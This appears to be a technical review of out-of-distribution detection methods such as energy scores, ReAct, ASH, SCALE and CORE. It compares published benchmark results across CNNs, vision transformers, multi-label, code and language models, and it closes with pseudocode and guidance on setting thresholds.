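*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tests OOD detection on images far from the usual datasets. Shah fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into five classes (four diseases and "healthy"). The OOD images were 8,041 photographs of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers. Flowers served as the near-OOD set because a farmer could easily photograph one by mistake.

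Some of the methods also trained on 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of images that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers. The first three result columns give AUROC. Balanced accuracy is accuracy averaged over the five leaf classes.

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | no | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Energy score | no | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 93.4% |
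| Separate yes/no outputs | no | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| WOODS | mixed with leaves, unlabelled | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 91.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra "OOD" class | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

The post hoc energy score was no better than chance on cars and worse than chance on flowers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of leaves, it also accepted 99.5% of cars. Its results hardly differed from those of softmax, and were slightly worse on flowers, although Shah introduces it as an improvement over softmax.

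Fine-tuning with the energy loss worked far better, but it lowered accuracy by about one point. Shah set m_in to the median energy of the validation leaves and m_out to the median energy of the validation outliers, both measured before fine-tuning, rather than reusing the margins Liu and colleagues had used for CIFAR. This sensibly adapts the method to a network whose logits have a different range.

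Adding a sixth class for outliers gave the best detection and accuracy in these results. Shah names energy fine-tuning as the best method after excluding the sixth class as an "approximate upper bound" because it uses labelled outliers. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning also rely on knowing which training images are outliers, and they use the same 1,600 images. The sixth-class method could do worse on OOD images less like the training outliers, though none of the three test sets was in its training data.

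The gap between 41.5% and 99.9% on flowers supports the objection that these methods answer the wrong question. The same pretrained network could learn to separate leaves from flowers almost perfectly, but training on leaves alone did not require it to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* lists an added class among the remedies that fail to solve the underlying problem, so this result is also evidence against part of its argument, at least for a narrow task.

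Training a separate yes/no output for each class requires no outliers. Each output predicts whether the image belongs to its class, independently of the other outputs. Adding the same amount to every logit changes these predictions, so the training constrains the absolute size of the logits, which softmax training does not. That may be why AUROC on flowers nearly doubled.

Shah did not test ReAct, ASH or SCALE. They might have helped, but the trend in OpenOOD gives little reason to expect it with five classes and an energy score at chance.

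### Which method leads on which suite?

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is the home of a public leaderboard for the benchmark. Version 1.5 was still the latest release in June 2026, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatically generated summary of the project's code, which by then included SCALE and AdaSCALE. Among the published results discussed here, these methods have the highest AUROC:

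| ID data | Post hoc, near-OOD | Post hoc, far-OOD | Changed training, near-OOD | Changed training, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KNN, 90.64% | ViM, 93.48% | Outlier Exposure, 94.82% | LogitNorm, 96.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum logit, 81.05% | Relative Mahalanobis, 82.92% | Outlier Exposure, 88.30% | RotPred, 88.40% |
| ImageNet-200 | Temperature-scaled softmax, 83.69% | ASH, 93.90% | Outlier Exposure, 84.84% | PixMix with ASH, 95.01% |
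| ImageNet-1K | SCALE, 81.36% | SCALE, 96.53% | ISH with SCALE, 84.01% | ISH with SCALE, 96.79% |

(RotPred also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. PixMix mixes other pictures into the training images.)

Outlier Exposure leads on CIFAR-100, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On the far-OOD sets, which look quite different, several methods that use no outliers beat it.

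Newer post hoc methods improve on older ones less than their own papers suggest. Guglielmo and Masana's energy results match those of Zhang and colleagues almost exactly, so we can compare the two papers' averages over all the OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, Ranked Activation Shift has an AUROC of 90.24%, compared with 92.2% for the older KNN. On CIFAR-100, it scores about the same as relative Mahalanobis (82.09% against 82.00%). ASH-S has the highest AUROC on ImageNet-200, at 90.51%.

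AdaSCALE-A is SCALE's strongest competitor on ImageNet-1K. In Regmi's tests on a ResNet-50, its near-OOD FPR95 was about 9 points lower than SCALE's. However, Regmi developed AdaSCALE-A, and the near-OOD data included ImageNet-O, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found in-distribution objects in a fifth of the images.

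## Do the methods carry over to transformers and to other tasks?

On vision transformers, ReAct still improves on the energy score, but ASH's performance collapses and SCALE often makes detection worse. Most of the results so far come from convolutional networks that end in ReLU units. Their penultimate activations are never negative, and an image typically produces a few large ones and many close to zero. ASH and SCALE rely on both properties.

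A vision transformer splits an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others. It usually ends with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which gives each image's features a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. Many of the resulting features are negative. Some convolutional networks also have negative features because they replace ReLU with smoother functions, such as GELU or SiLU, that let small negative values through. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate networks on an ImageNet leaderboard, and eight can have negative penultimate activations.

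### Why negative activations break the scaling factor

ASH-S and SCALE multiply activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of all the activations and s₂ is the sum of the largest ones. The ratio s₁/s₂ is at least 1 in a ReLU network because no activation is negative. In other networks, negative activations reduce s₁, so the ratio can fall below 1. The vectors below contain numbers with the same magnitudes but different signs. At p = 75, s₂ includes only the 4.

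| Activations | s₁ | s₁/s₂ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 4, 2, −1, −3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 4, −1, −2, −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

In a ReLU network, the ratio measures how evenly an image's activations are spread. Here the spread of sizes is the same in every row, but the factor varies twentyfold, and it shrinks the activations in the last row.

LayerNorm makes every image's features sum to zero before the learned scale and shift, so without those s₁ would be zero for every image. The learned scale and shift make s₁ vary, but not in a way that reflects how evenly the activations are spread. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) plots the ratio for three ImageNet networks. The ratio was clearly larger for ID images in a ResNet-50, but in two transformers it didn't separate ID from OOD images and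 was sometimes larger for OOD images.

Pruning causes a different problem. ASH keeps only the highest activations, so it discards negative activations that can be evidence for a class. For example, an activation of −3 with a weight of −0.5 adds 1.5 to a logit.

### Results on ViT and Swin

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested the methods on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows. Kim and colleagues tested the same two architectures with different trained weights. The table shows AUROC in percent for ImageNet, averaged over SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The first number in each cell is for Yang and colleagues' network and the second is for Kim and colleagues'.

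| Method | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 79.9 / 80.6 | 86.4 / 79.3 |
| Energy score | 79.5 / 72.1 | 86.2 / 64.2 |
| ReAct | 82.4 / 78.7 | 88.3 / 81.5 |
| ASH | 37.0 / 22.9 | 55.3 / 23.6 |
| SCALE | 71.5 / 68.3 | 86.9 / 63.6 |

(The ASH row may mix variants. Kim and colleagues used ASH-S, while Yang and colleagues describe only the pruning step.)

ASH performs well below chance on ViT-B/16, though Yang and colleagues describe the result as near chance. Its AUROC over all eight of their OOD sets is 36.8%, so an OOD image usually scores higher than an ID image. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ASH accepts 98.5% of OOD images.

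The pruning step seems to cause most of this failure. On a ViT-B/16, Guglielmo and Masana measured AUROCs of 22.32% for ASH-P, which only prunes, and 22.68% for ASH-S, which also scales. SCALE, which only scales, had 68.64%, much closer to the plain energy score's 72.35%. Kim and colleagues' results also support this explanation. On ViT-B/16, VRA, which sets low activations to zero and clips high ones, had an AUROC of 41.40%, compared with 78.71% for ReAct, which only clips high ones.

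ReAct probably carries over because it uses no sums and doesn't change negative activations. In Kim and colleagues' plots for networks with negative activations, extreme values, both positive and negative, are more common in OOD images. ReAct removes only the positive extremes, but that is enough to help on all four networks in the table.

ASH and SCALE also struggle on convolutional networks without ReLU, so attention itself isn't the cause. On ConvNeXt-B, which uses GELU, ASH-S had an AUROC of 26.60%. On EfficientNet-B1, which uses SiLU, SCALE had 50.79%, compared with 66.60% for the energy score. On ConvNeXt-B, however, SCALE improved the energy score's very weak AUROC from 57.63% to 64.32%.

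### The energy score and the training recipe

The plain energy score also loses its advantage over softmax on these networks. Kim and colleagues compared the two on ten ImageNet networks. Softmax had the higher AUROC on seven of them, and energy had it on the three whose activations are never negative. On ConvNeXt-B, the difference was 23 points.

The maximum logit had an AUROC of 73.80% on ConvNeXt-B, 16 points above the energy score, although the two had nearly tied in earlier comparisons. The energy score equals the largest logit plus −log(softmax score), and the second term is larger for uncertain images, which are more often OOD. Kim and colleagues found that the largest logit in ConvNeXt-B made up 94.3% of the energy score on average for ID images but only 87.9% for OOD images, so the second term raised OOD scores by a larger proportion.

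Training choices could make this effect stronger. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the rest evenly. With 1,000 classes, the ideal logit for the correct class is then only log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, above the others. If the other 999 logits are zero, the energy score changes as follows:

| Largest logit | Energy score |
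|---|---|
| 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 7.05 |
| 0 | 6.91 |

Lowering the largest logit from 5 to 0 changes the energy score by only 0.14, so adding 0.2 to all of an image's logits would more than offset that change. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also discourages extreme probabilities and could have a similar effect. This is a possible but untested explanation for the results on ConvNeXt-B.

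Results depended heavily on which of the two trained Swin-B networks was used. On the same five OOD sets, the energy score's AUROC was 86.2% with one and 64.2% with the other. SCALE slightly beat softmax with the first network but was 16 points behind it with the second. Yang and colleagues took their weights from Hugging Face, while Kim and colleagues took theirs from torchvision wherever it offered them. The gap could come from the training recipe, the image preparation or both.

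The clearest evidence for convolutional networks is the OpenOOD comparison of augmentation methods on a fixed ResNet-50. Most of the methods improved ASH's performance on near-OOD images but worsened it on far-OOD images.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. On an ordinary ResNet-18, ReAct and the energy score nearly tied, at 80.4% and 80.3%. On a WideResNet trained with AugMix, ReAct scored 75.9%, below the energy score's 77.2%. The two models differ in architecture as well as training, so augmentation may not be the reason ReAct did worse.

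### Repairing the scaling factor

The simplest remedy is to apply ReLU before computing the factor, so that only positive activations count. LTS, which scales the logits, already does this. Kim and colleagues did the same for SCALE and then tried absolute values instead:

$$r_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\sum_j |h_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{top}} |h_j|}$$

where "top" contains the activations whose absolute values are above the p-th percentile. For 4, 2, −1 and −3, applying ReLU first gives a ratio of 6/4 = 1.5, and absolute values give 10/4 = 2.5. All three vectors in the earlier example now have the same ratio. For a ReLU network nothing changes.

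Their full method also uses the last layer's weights. It splits the largest logit into contributions that raise it, with total C_p, and contributions that lower it, with total size C_n. The share of lowering contributions is the anti-coherence A, and the method subtracts a multiple of it from the ratio:

$$A = \frac{C_n}{C_p + C_n}, \qquad r_{\text{anti}} = r_{\text{abs}} - \lambda A$$

Suppose the predicted class has weights of 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4 for the activations 4, 2, −1 and −3. The contributions are 2.0, −0.4, −0.3 and 1.2, so C_p is 3.2, C_n is 0.7 and A is 0.18. With an illustrative λ of 2, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.14 and the factor from 12.2 to 8.5. An image with more conflicting evidence for its predicted class gets a smaller factor. In Kim and colleagues' plots, OOD images tended to have a larger A than in-distribution images on every network.

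The table gives AUROC in percent over the same five OOD sets. The last three columns are versions of SCALE.

| Network | Softmax | SCALE | ReLU first | Absolute values | With anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Swin-B | 79.3 | 63.6 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 83.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
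| BEiTv2-B | 83.8 | 66.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3 | 64.3 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |

Applying ReLU first recovers much of the loss on most networks but never beats the softmax score. Taking absolute values beats it on three of the seven networks. Only the full method beats it on all seven, by 0.4 to 6 points. These gains are much smaller than its gains over SCALE.

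On networks whose activations are never negative, the method improves ImageNet results only slightly (from 90.24% to 90.65% on a ResNet-50). The gain is larger for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where average AUROC rises from SCALE's 86.21% to 91.62%, above the energy score's 89.64%. On CIFAR-100, the method does worse than several baselines, and Kim and colleagues suspect this is because each class has few images.

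Other shaping methods avoid the problem without using a repaired ratio. The function that Zhao and colleagues fit to ID data can use separate multipliers for negative activations. It averaged 84.74% over Kim and colleagues' ten networks, compared with 85.81% for anti-coherence scaling. Ranked Activation Shift, which uses only the order of the activations, scored 81.48% on Guglielmo and Masana's ViT-B/16, about 9 points above the energy score. Catalyst and DAVIS don't apply directly to ViT because it has no channel averages for them to replace or supplement.

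### CORE adds a second score

CORE leaves the activations unchanged and adds a score to the energy score. It splits the feature vector h into a part along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it:

$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

Only the first part affects the predicted class's logit. Yang and colleagues found that residuals of ID images from the same class tend to point in a similar direction, while those of OOD images assigned to that class often don't. CORE therefore works as follows:

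1. For each class, average the residuals of some training images and store the direction of the average.
2. For a test image, compute the cosine between its residual and the stored direction for its predicted class.
3. Standardize this cosine and the energy score, using their means and standard deviations on ID data, and add them.

If w is (2, 0, 0) and the stored direction is (0, 1, 0), the feature vectors (3, 4, 3) and (3, −4, 3) both give the predicted class a logit of 6, ignoring the constant. Their residuals, (0, 4, 3) and (0, −4, 3), have cosines of 0.8 and −0.8 with the stored direction, so CORE can distinguish them.

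The next table gives the average AUROC for each network, in percent, over eight OOD sets. MDS++ is a Mahalanobis detector that first rescales every feature vector to the same length.

| Network and ID data | Energy score | Residual cosine | CORE | MDS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 81.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
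| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.3 |

CORE beats both of its components on every network, but it does not always beat other methods. On ViT-B/16 it is only 0.2 points ahead of MDS++, and its FPR95 of 61.8% is worse than the plain energy score's 60.7% and ReAct's 57.7%. On CIFAR-100, ComboOOD, which combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, is 4 to 6 points better than CORE. But ComboOOD drops to 71.2% on ViT-B/16, so CORE's main strength is that it never does badly in these tests.

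The experiments on ImageNet gave each method only about 13 training images per class. On ViT-B/16, the nearest-neighbour detector KNN had an AUROC of 44.8% in this setting. With the whole training set, KNN reached 77.8%, while CORE rose only to 85.1%. KNN therefore did poorly in the main comparison mostly because it had little stored data.

The residual affects the logits of the other classes, although Yang and colleagues describe it as everything the classifier discards. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so the logits probably determine the whole feature vector. The energy score loses the residual's direction because it compresses all the logits into one number.

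The sum's benefit seems to come from averaging two signals that are only weakly correlated. The paper also explains the sum as flagging an image if either score is abnormal, but if one score is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below, they cancel and the image is not flagged. A soft minimum, which is closer to the described rule, did slightly worse than the sum (83.8% against 84.9%).

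### Images with several labels

A photograph can contain a dog, a car and a person, and a multi-label network makes a separate yes/no prediction for each. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, adapted the energy score to such networks by adding up one energy per label:

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{f_i(x)}\right)$$

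The method, called JointEnergy, sums one term per label. For logits of 4, −5 and −5, the score is 4.03. If a second object is recognised and the logits are 4, 3 and −5, the terms are 4.02, 3.05 and 0.01, and the score rises to 7.07. The ordinary log-sum-exp rises only from 4.00 to 4.31, and the maximum logit stays at 4.

Wang and colleagues interpret the score through the density of images, which raises the same difficulties as it does for ordinary classifiers. The formula allows a simpler interpretation, because each term is minus the logarithm of the network's probability that label i is absent, 1/(1 + e^{f_i}). If the labels are independent, JointEnergy is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the image contains none of the known labels, which is close to what a detector of new classes should measure. The independence assumption is doubtful, since cars and roads often appear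 together, but *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) cites a later analysis that still found joint energy to be the optimal probabilistic approach.

The experiments used a DenseNet-121 for each of three photograph collections, with a selection of ImageNet classes as OOD data. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent.

| Score | MS-COCO (80 labels) | PASCAL-VOC (20) | NUS-WIDE (81) |
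|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 43.53 / 89.11 | 45.06 / 89.22 | 56.46 / 83.58 |
| Mahalanobis | 46.86 / 88.59 | 41.74 / 88.65 | 62.67 / 84.02 |
| Sum of logits | 95.46 / 61.81 | 87.18 / 72.68 | 96.53 / 51.75 |
| Sum of probabilities | 45.04 / 89.32 | 38.57 / 86.53 | 50.84 / 83.82 |
| JointEnergy | 33.48 / 92.70 | 41.01 / 91.10 | 48.98 / 88.30 |

Summing raw logits fails, probably because dozens of strongly negative logits for absent labels outweigh the few positive ones. JointEnergy avoids this because an absent label contributes almost nothing to its score. It has the best AUROC on all three collections, though the sum of probabilities has a lower FPR95 on PASCAL-VOC. The comparison leaves out the ordinary log-sum-exp.

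### Models of source code

*Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui and Yu, 2021) applied the energy score to networks that sort C programs into 104 classes by what they do. The OOD programs came from CodeNet, a large public collection. The table shows AUROC in percent. The last column gives results for networks trained with the energy loss, using other CodeNet programs as outliers.

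| Network | Softmax | ODIN | Energy | Energy, outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based CNN | 14.7 | 52.0 | 74.1 | 99.95 |
| TreeCaps | 25.5 | 62.8 | 84.3 | 99.95 |
| Bi-LSTM | 9.7 | 48.5 | 82.3 | 95.8 |
| Transformer | 20.9 | 60.6 | 74.0 | 99.97 |

The energy score performs best among the scores that don't use outlier training, but the softmax results are so far below chance that reversing the softmax score would beat the energy score on three of the four networks. Either these networks systematically gave higher confidence to CodeNet programs, or something went wrong in the evaluation.

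The results after outlier training are near-perfect, but the training outliers and the test programs both came from CodeNet, so the network may have learned to recognise that collection rather than unfamiliar code in general. The paper also lists the same swapped margin ranges as Liu and colleagues' main text, which leaves the settings uncertain. Classification accuracy didn't fall after outlier training, and the transformer's rose from 93.49% to 93.80%.

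In a second task, predicting the name of a Java method from its code, Bui and Yu used the score to find predictions that were likely to be wrong. Discarding the 64% of test methods that the detector flagged raised F1, a measure of how well the predicted names match, from 39.86% to 74.38%. Discarding the same number at random gave 44.34%. All the Java methods came from the nominally ID test set, so the gain measures how well the score detects errors rather than OOD inputs.

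### Language models

A language model produces a new set of logits for every token it writes, with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. An energy score for a whole answer therefore has to combine many log-sum-exps. *D²HScore* (2025) and *HIDE and Seek* (2025) both use the log-sum-exp of a language model's logits as a baseline for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but wrong answers. *D²HScore* averages it over the answer's tokens, with T = 0.7.

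*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also aims to detect wrong answers, but uses the logit of each chosen token instead of the log-sum-exp. The method builds on semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If every sampled answer has the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable even when it is wrong. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong.

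Semantic Energy averages the raw logits of the tokens in each answer, adds these averages over a group of answers, and divides by the total number of samples n:

$$U = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{answers in group}} \text{mean logit of the answer's tokens}$$

U combines agreement between answers with the size of their logits, and lower values mean less uncertainty. If five answers all agree and have a mean logit of 20, U is −20. If only three of the five agree, with the same mean logit, U for their group is −12. If all five agree but their mean logit is 15, U is −15.

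Ma and colleagues tested it on two sets of factual questions, CSQA in Chinese and TriviaQA in English. AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
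| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

On unanimous answers, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 50% because it gives them all the same value. The average improvement of about 13 points on these answers shows that the logits contain some information about correctness, but an AUROC of 59% to 67% is still weak.

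The comparison also can't show that raw logits are better than probabilities, because semantic entropy was the only baseline. The average log probability of the chosen tokens could also have distinguished one unanimous answer from another. Ma and colleagues assume that the normalising sum is constant across tokens, but cross-entropy training doesn't fix the absolute size of the logits here, just as it doesn't in image classifiers.

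A model can answer a familiar question wrongly and an unfamiliar one correctly, so these AUROCs don't measure OOD detection. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) addresses another task, ranking scientific hypotheses. It uses the raw logits of each hypothesis's tokens instead of asking a language model to judge them.

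## What does detection cost, and how is a detector set up?

Energy scores and activation shaping add very little computation to classifying an image. Hassan and colleagues report that one pass through a ResNet-50 takes 5.42 billion operations, and the extra steps add less than 0.1% to that. In the table, each multiplication, addition, comparison and exponential counts as one operation.

| Extra step | Operations | Share of one pass |
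|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp of 1,000 logits | about 4,000 | 0.00007% |
| ReAct's clip of 2,048 activations | 2,048 | 0.00004% |
| Percentile for ASH or SCALE | about 16,000 | 0.0003% |
| Sums and scaling for SCALE | about 4,300 | 0.00008% |
| Second pass through the last layer | about 4.1 million | 0.08% |

The last row is by far the largest because the last layer has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, so a second pass through it takes about 2 million multiplications and as many additions. A system needs this second pass only if it predicts the class from the original activations and computes the score from the shaped ones.

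Computing the percentile takes more computation than clipping because the program has to find the largest activations first. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) gives this computation as proportional to m log k, where m is the number of activations and k is the number above the cut-off. For m = 2,048 and p = 90, k is about 205 and m log₂ k is about 16,000.

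Liu and Qin point out that computing exponentials can be slow on small devices, which often have to use large look-up tables. The maximum logit needs no exponentials and detects out-of-distribution inputs about as well as the energy score, so it is a sensible substitute on these devices.

### Measured times

The evidence that ReAct, ASH and SCALE add little running time comes from operation counts like these, because none of the published timings discussed here covers the three methods. Liu and Qin combine all three with their own score but report no times for the combinations. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes ASH in one place as adding no computation and in another as adding a slight overhead. Hassan and colleagues' figure for Catalyst, at most 0.01% of a forward pass, is also an operation count. A large slowdown is unlikely with so few operations,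 but a GPU also spends time starting each step and moving data, so the real overhead could be well above 0.1%.

Liu and Qin timed several detectors, including the energy score, on a Tesla T4 GPU with networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their own method, fDBD, averages the distances from an image's feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes, then divides that average by the vector's distance from the mean of the training features. FPR95 is averaged over four OOD sets.

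| Method | ResNet-18, time per image | DenseNet-101, time per image | ResNet-18, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.53 ms | 0.87 ms | 60.78% |
| Energy score | 0.53 ms | 0.90 ms | 44.88% |
| fDBD | 0.53 ms | 0.88 ms | 31.09% |
| ViM | 0.70 ms | 0.95 ms | 32.24% |
| ODIN | 1.34 ms | 3.04 ms | 42.72% |
| KNN | 1.95 ms | 1.86 ms | 33.66% |
| Mahalanobis | 2.83 ms | 7.55 ms | 36.35% |

ODIN takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as the softmax score because methods of this type need a forward pass, a backpropagation to get the gradient, and a second forward pass (*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2020). Despite the extra time, ODIN's FPR95 on the ResNet-18 is only 2 points better than the energy score's. Liu and Qin's ImageNet table lists ODIN at 7.05 ms and the energy score at 7.04 ms, but 0.01 ms is far too short for backpropagation and another forward pass. They took both figures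 from an earlier paper, so the CIFAR-10 times are a better guide.

Regmi's AdaSCALE needs the same extra passes, so its running time is probably closer to ODIN's than to SCALE's.

KNN's main overhead is storage. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and keeping 2,048 features for each at four bytes per number takes about 10.5 GB, roughly a hundred times the size of ResNet-50 itself. Searching them all raised the time per image from 7.04 to 10.31 ms. Keeping features for only 1% of the images cuts storage to about 105 MB. This removed the measured slowdown and raised FPR95 only from 53.97% to 54.32%.

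Estimates of how much time the Mahalanobis detector adds vary widely. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found, in what it calls a naive benchmark, that the detector took 18% longer than a plain forward pass on a ResNet-50 and 112% longer on a ViT-B/16. The energy score added no measurable time on the ResNet-50 and 5% on the ViT. *XOOD* (2022) reports a more than tenfold increase for Mahalanobis on CIFAR networks and argues that research has largely neglected inference time.

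Part of this range probably comes from differences in implementation. Some versions combine several layers or add noise to the image, and even the basic formula can be fast or slow to compute. Computing the distance to each of 1,000 class means separately takes about 1,000 × 2,048², or 4.2 billion, multiplications. A program can get the same distances with about 6 million by transforming the feature vector once, using a matrix square root of the inverse covariance, and comparing it with class means transformed in advance.

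### The procedure

The following pseudocode works for ReAct, ASH and SCALE. W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, and `shape` applies the chosen method's rule.

```
function score(h):
    g = shape(copy of h)
    z = W·g + b
    m = max(z)
    return m + log(sum(exp(z - m)))

# once, before use
for each held-out ID image:
    h = penultimate activations
    store score(h)
threshold = 5th percentile of the stored scores

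# for every new image
h = penultimate activations
if score(h) >= threshold:
    return class with the largest value of W·h + b
else:
    flag the image as OOD
```

The function shapes a copy because the class should come from the original activations. If the code overwrites h, the network classifies from the shaped values and can lose accuracy. Using separate activations for classification and detection takes only one extra matrix multiplication here and avoids ASH's loss of accuracy, although *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a parallel setup as cumbersome and presents using one set for both tasks as an advantage. Separate activations matter less for SCALE, which barely affects accuracy. As Sun and colleagues note for ReAct, the system needs to classify from the original activations only after it accepts an image, so it can skip the class prediction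 for flagged images.

The function subtracts the largest logit m before taking exponentials, to prevent overflow. A 32-bit number can't hold e^z once z exceeds about 88, and SCALE can easily produce logits that large, since a scaling factor of 17 turns a logit of 10 into 170. Without the subtraction, every image with such logits would get an infinite score, and the detector couldn't rank them. Subtracting m makes the largest exponential e⁰ = 1, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of classes.

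The program must add m back afterwards. Without m, the result is minus the logarithm of the softmax score, which is highest for the least confident images. The detector would then accept uncertain images and flag confident ones.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold should be based on scores from ID images that the network did not train on. Training tends to raise the scores of the images it uses, so a threshold based on those scores would be too high and reject more than 5% of new ID images.

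With n held-out images, the share of new ID images that the detector rejects typically differs from 5% by about √(0.05 × 0.95/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 images, 0.7 for 1,000 and 0.2 for 10,000. A thousand images are enough for most purposes.

A threshold is valid only for one combination of network, image preparation and shaping rule. SCALE, for example, can multiply the logits by 5 for one image and by 38 for another, so a threshold chosen for the plain energy score would be meaningless after scaling. Anyone who retrains the network, compresses it or changes p has to recompute the threshold.

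### Choosing p without OOD data

Setting the threshold requires only ID images. The percentile p is harder to choose because its best value depends on the OOD images, and there are three common ways to choose it.

Anyone can generate noise images, and they worked for ReAct on the ResNet-50. But noise may be too easy to detect. If the detector catches all of it at several values of p, the test can't show which of those values would work best on near-OOD photographs.

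**A held-out OOD set.** OpenOOD provides real OOD images for tuning. Hassan and colleagues give this as one reason for not using that benchmark, because a real system may have no such images. Even when they are available, the best p for one kind of OOD image can be poor for another. The appendix on ASH gives these FPR95 values for ASH-S on an ImageNet VGG-16:

| OOD set | No shaping | p = 90 | p = 95 | p = 99 |
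|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 51.35% | 47.14% | 38.36% | 29.30% |
| Textures | 44.24% | 44.43% | 39.08% | 43.60% |

Tuning on textures would lead to a choice of 95, which makes FPR95 on plants 9 points higher than necessary. The 99 chosen by tuning on plants would lose nearly all the benefit on textures.

Copying a published default setting takes no effort and works well on the same network. On a different network it can fail badly, as ASH-B's ImageNet setting of p = 65 does on a DenseNet-121. The ASH paper's caption for the DenseNet-121 results nevertheless lists p = 65 as the better setting, so a reader who trusts the caption will choose the wrong one.

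Defaults also change as people pass them on. Liu and Qin give ReAct's percentile as 80 in one part of their paper and 90 in another, and ReAct detects much worse at 80 on the ResNet-50. The pytorch-ood library's default for ASH-S differs from the published setting. For ReAct, it is important to copy the percentile and not the cut-off, because the 90th percentile is 1.00 on the ResNet-50 but 1.33 on MobileNet-v2.

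A safer approach is to try a range of percentiles on several substitutes for OOD data, such as noise, altered ID images and unrelated photographs, and choose a value that does reasonably well on all of them. The comparison should include the energy score without shaping. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, for example, detection was better without ASH.

### How many alarms are right?

The share of flagged images that are OOD depends on how common OOD images are, so it can be low even when FPR95 is low. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD, and uses ASH-B with the average FPR95 of 22.73% from the ImageNet tests. It catches about 77 of the 100 OOD images, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, or 495. Only about 13.5% of the 572 flagged images are OOD.

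A better detector hardly changes this, as the same calculation shows for other methods on the ResNet-50:

| Detector | FPR95 | OOD images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 58.41% | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 69 | 495 | 12.2% |
| ASH-B | 22.73% | 77 | 495 | 13.5% |
| Perfect at this threshold | 0% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% |

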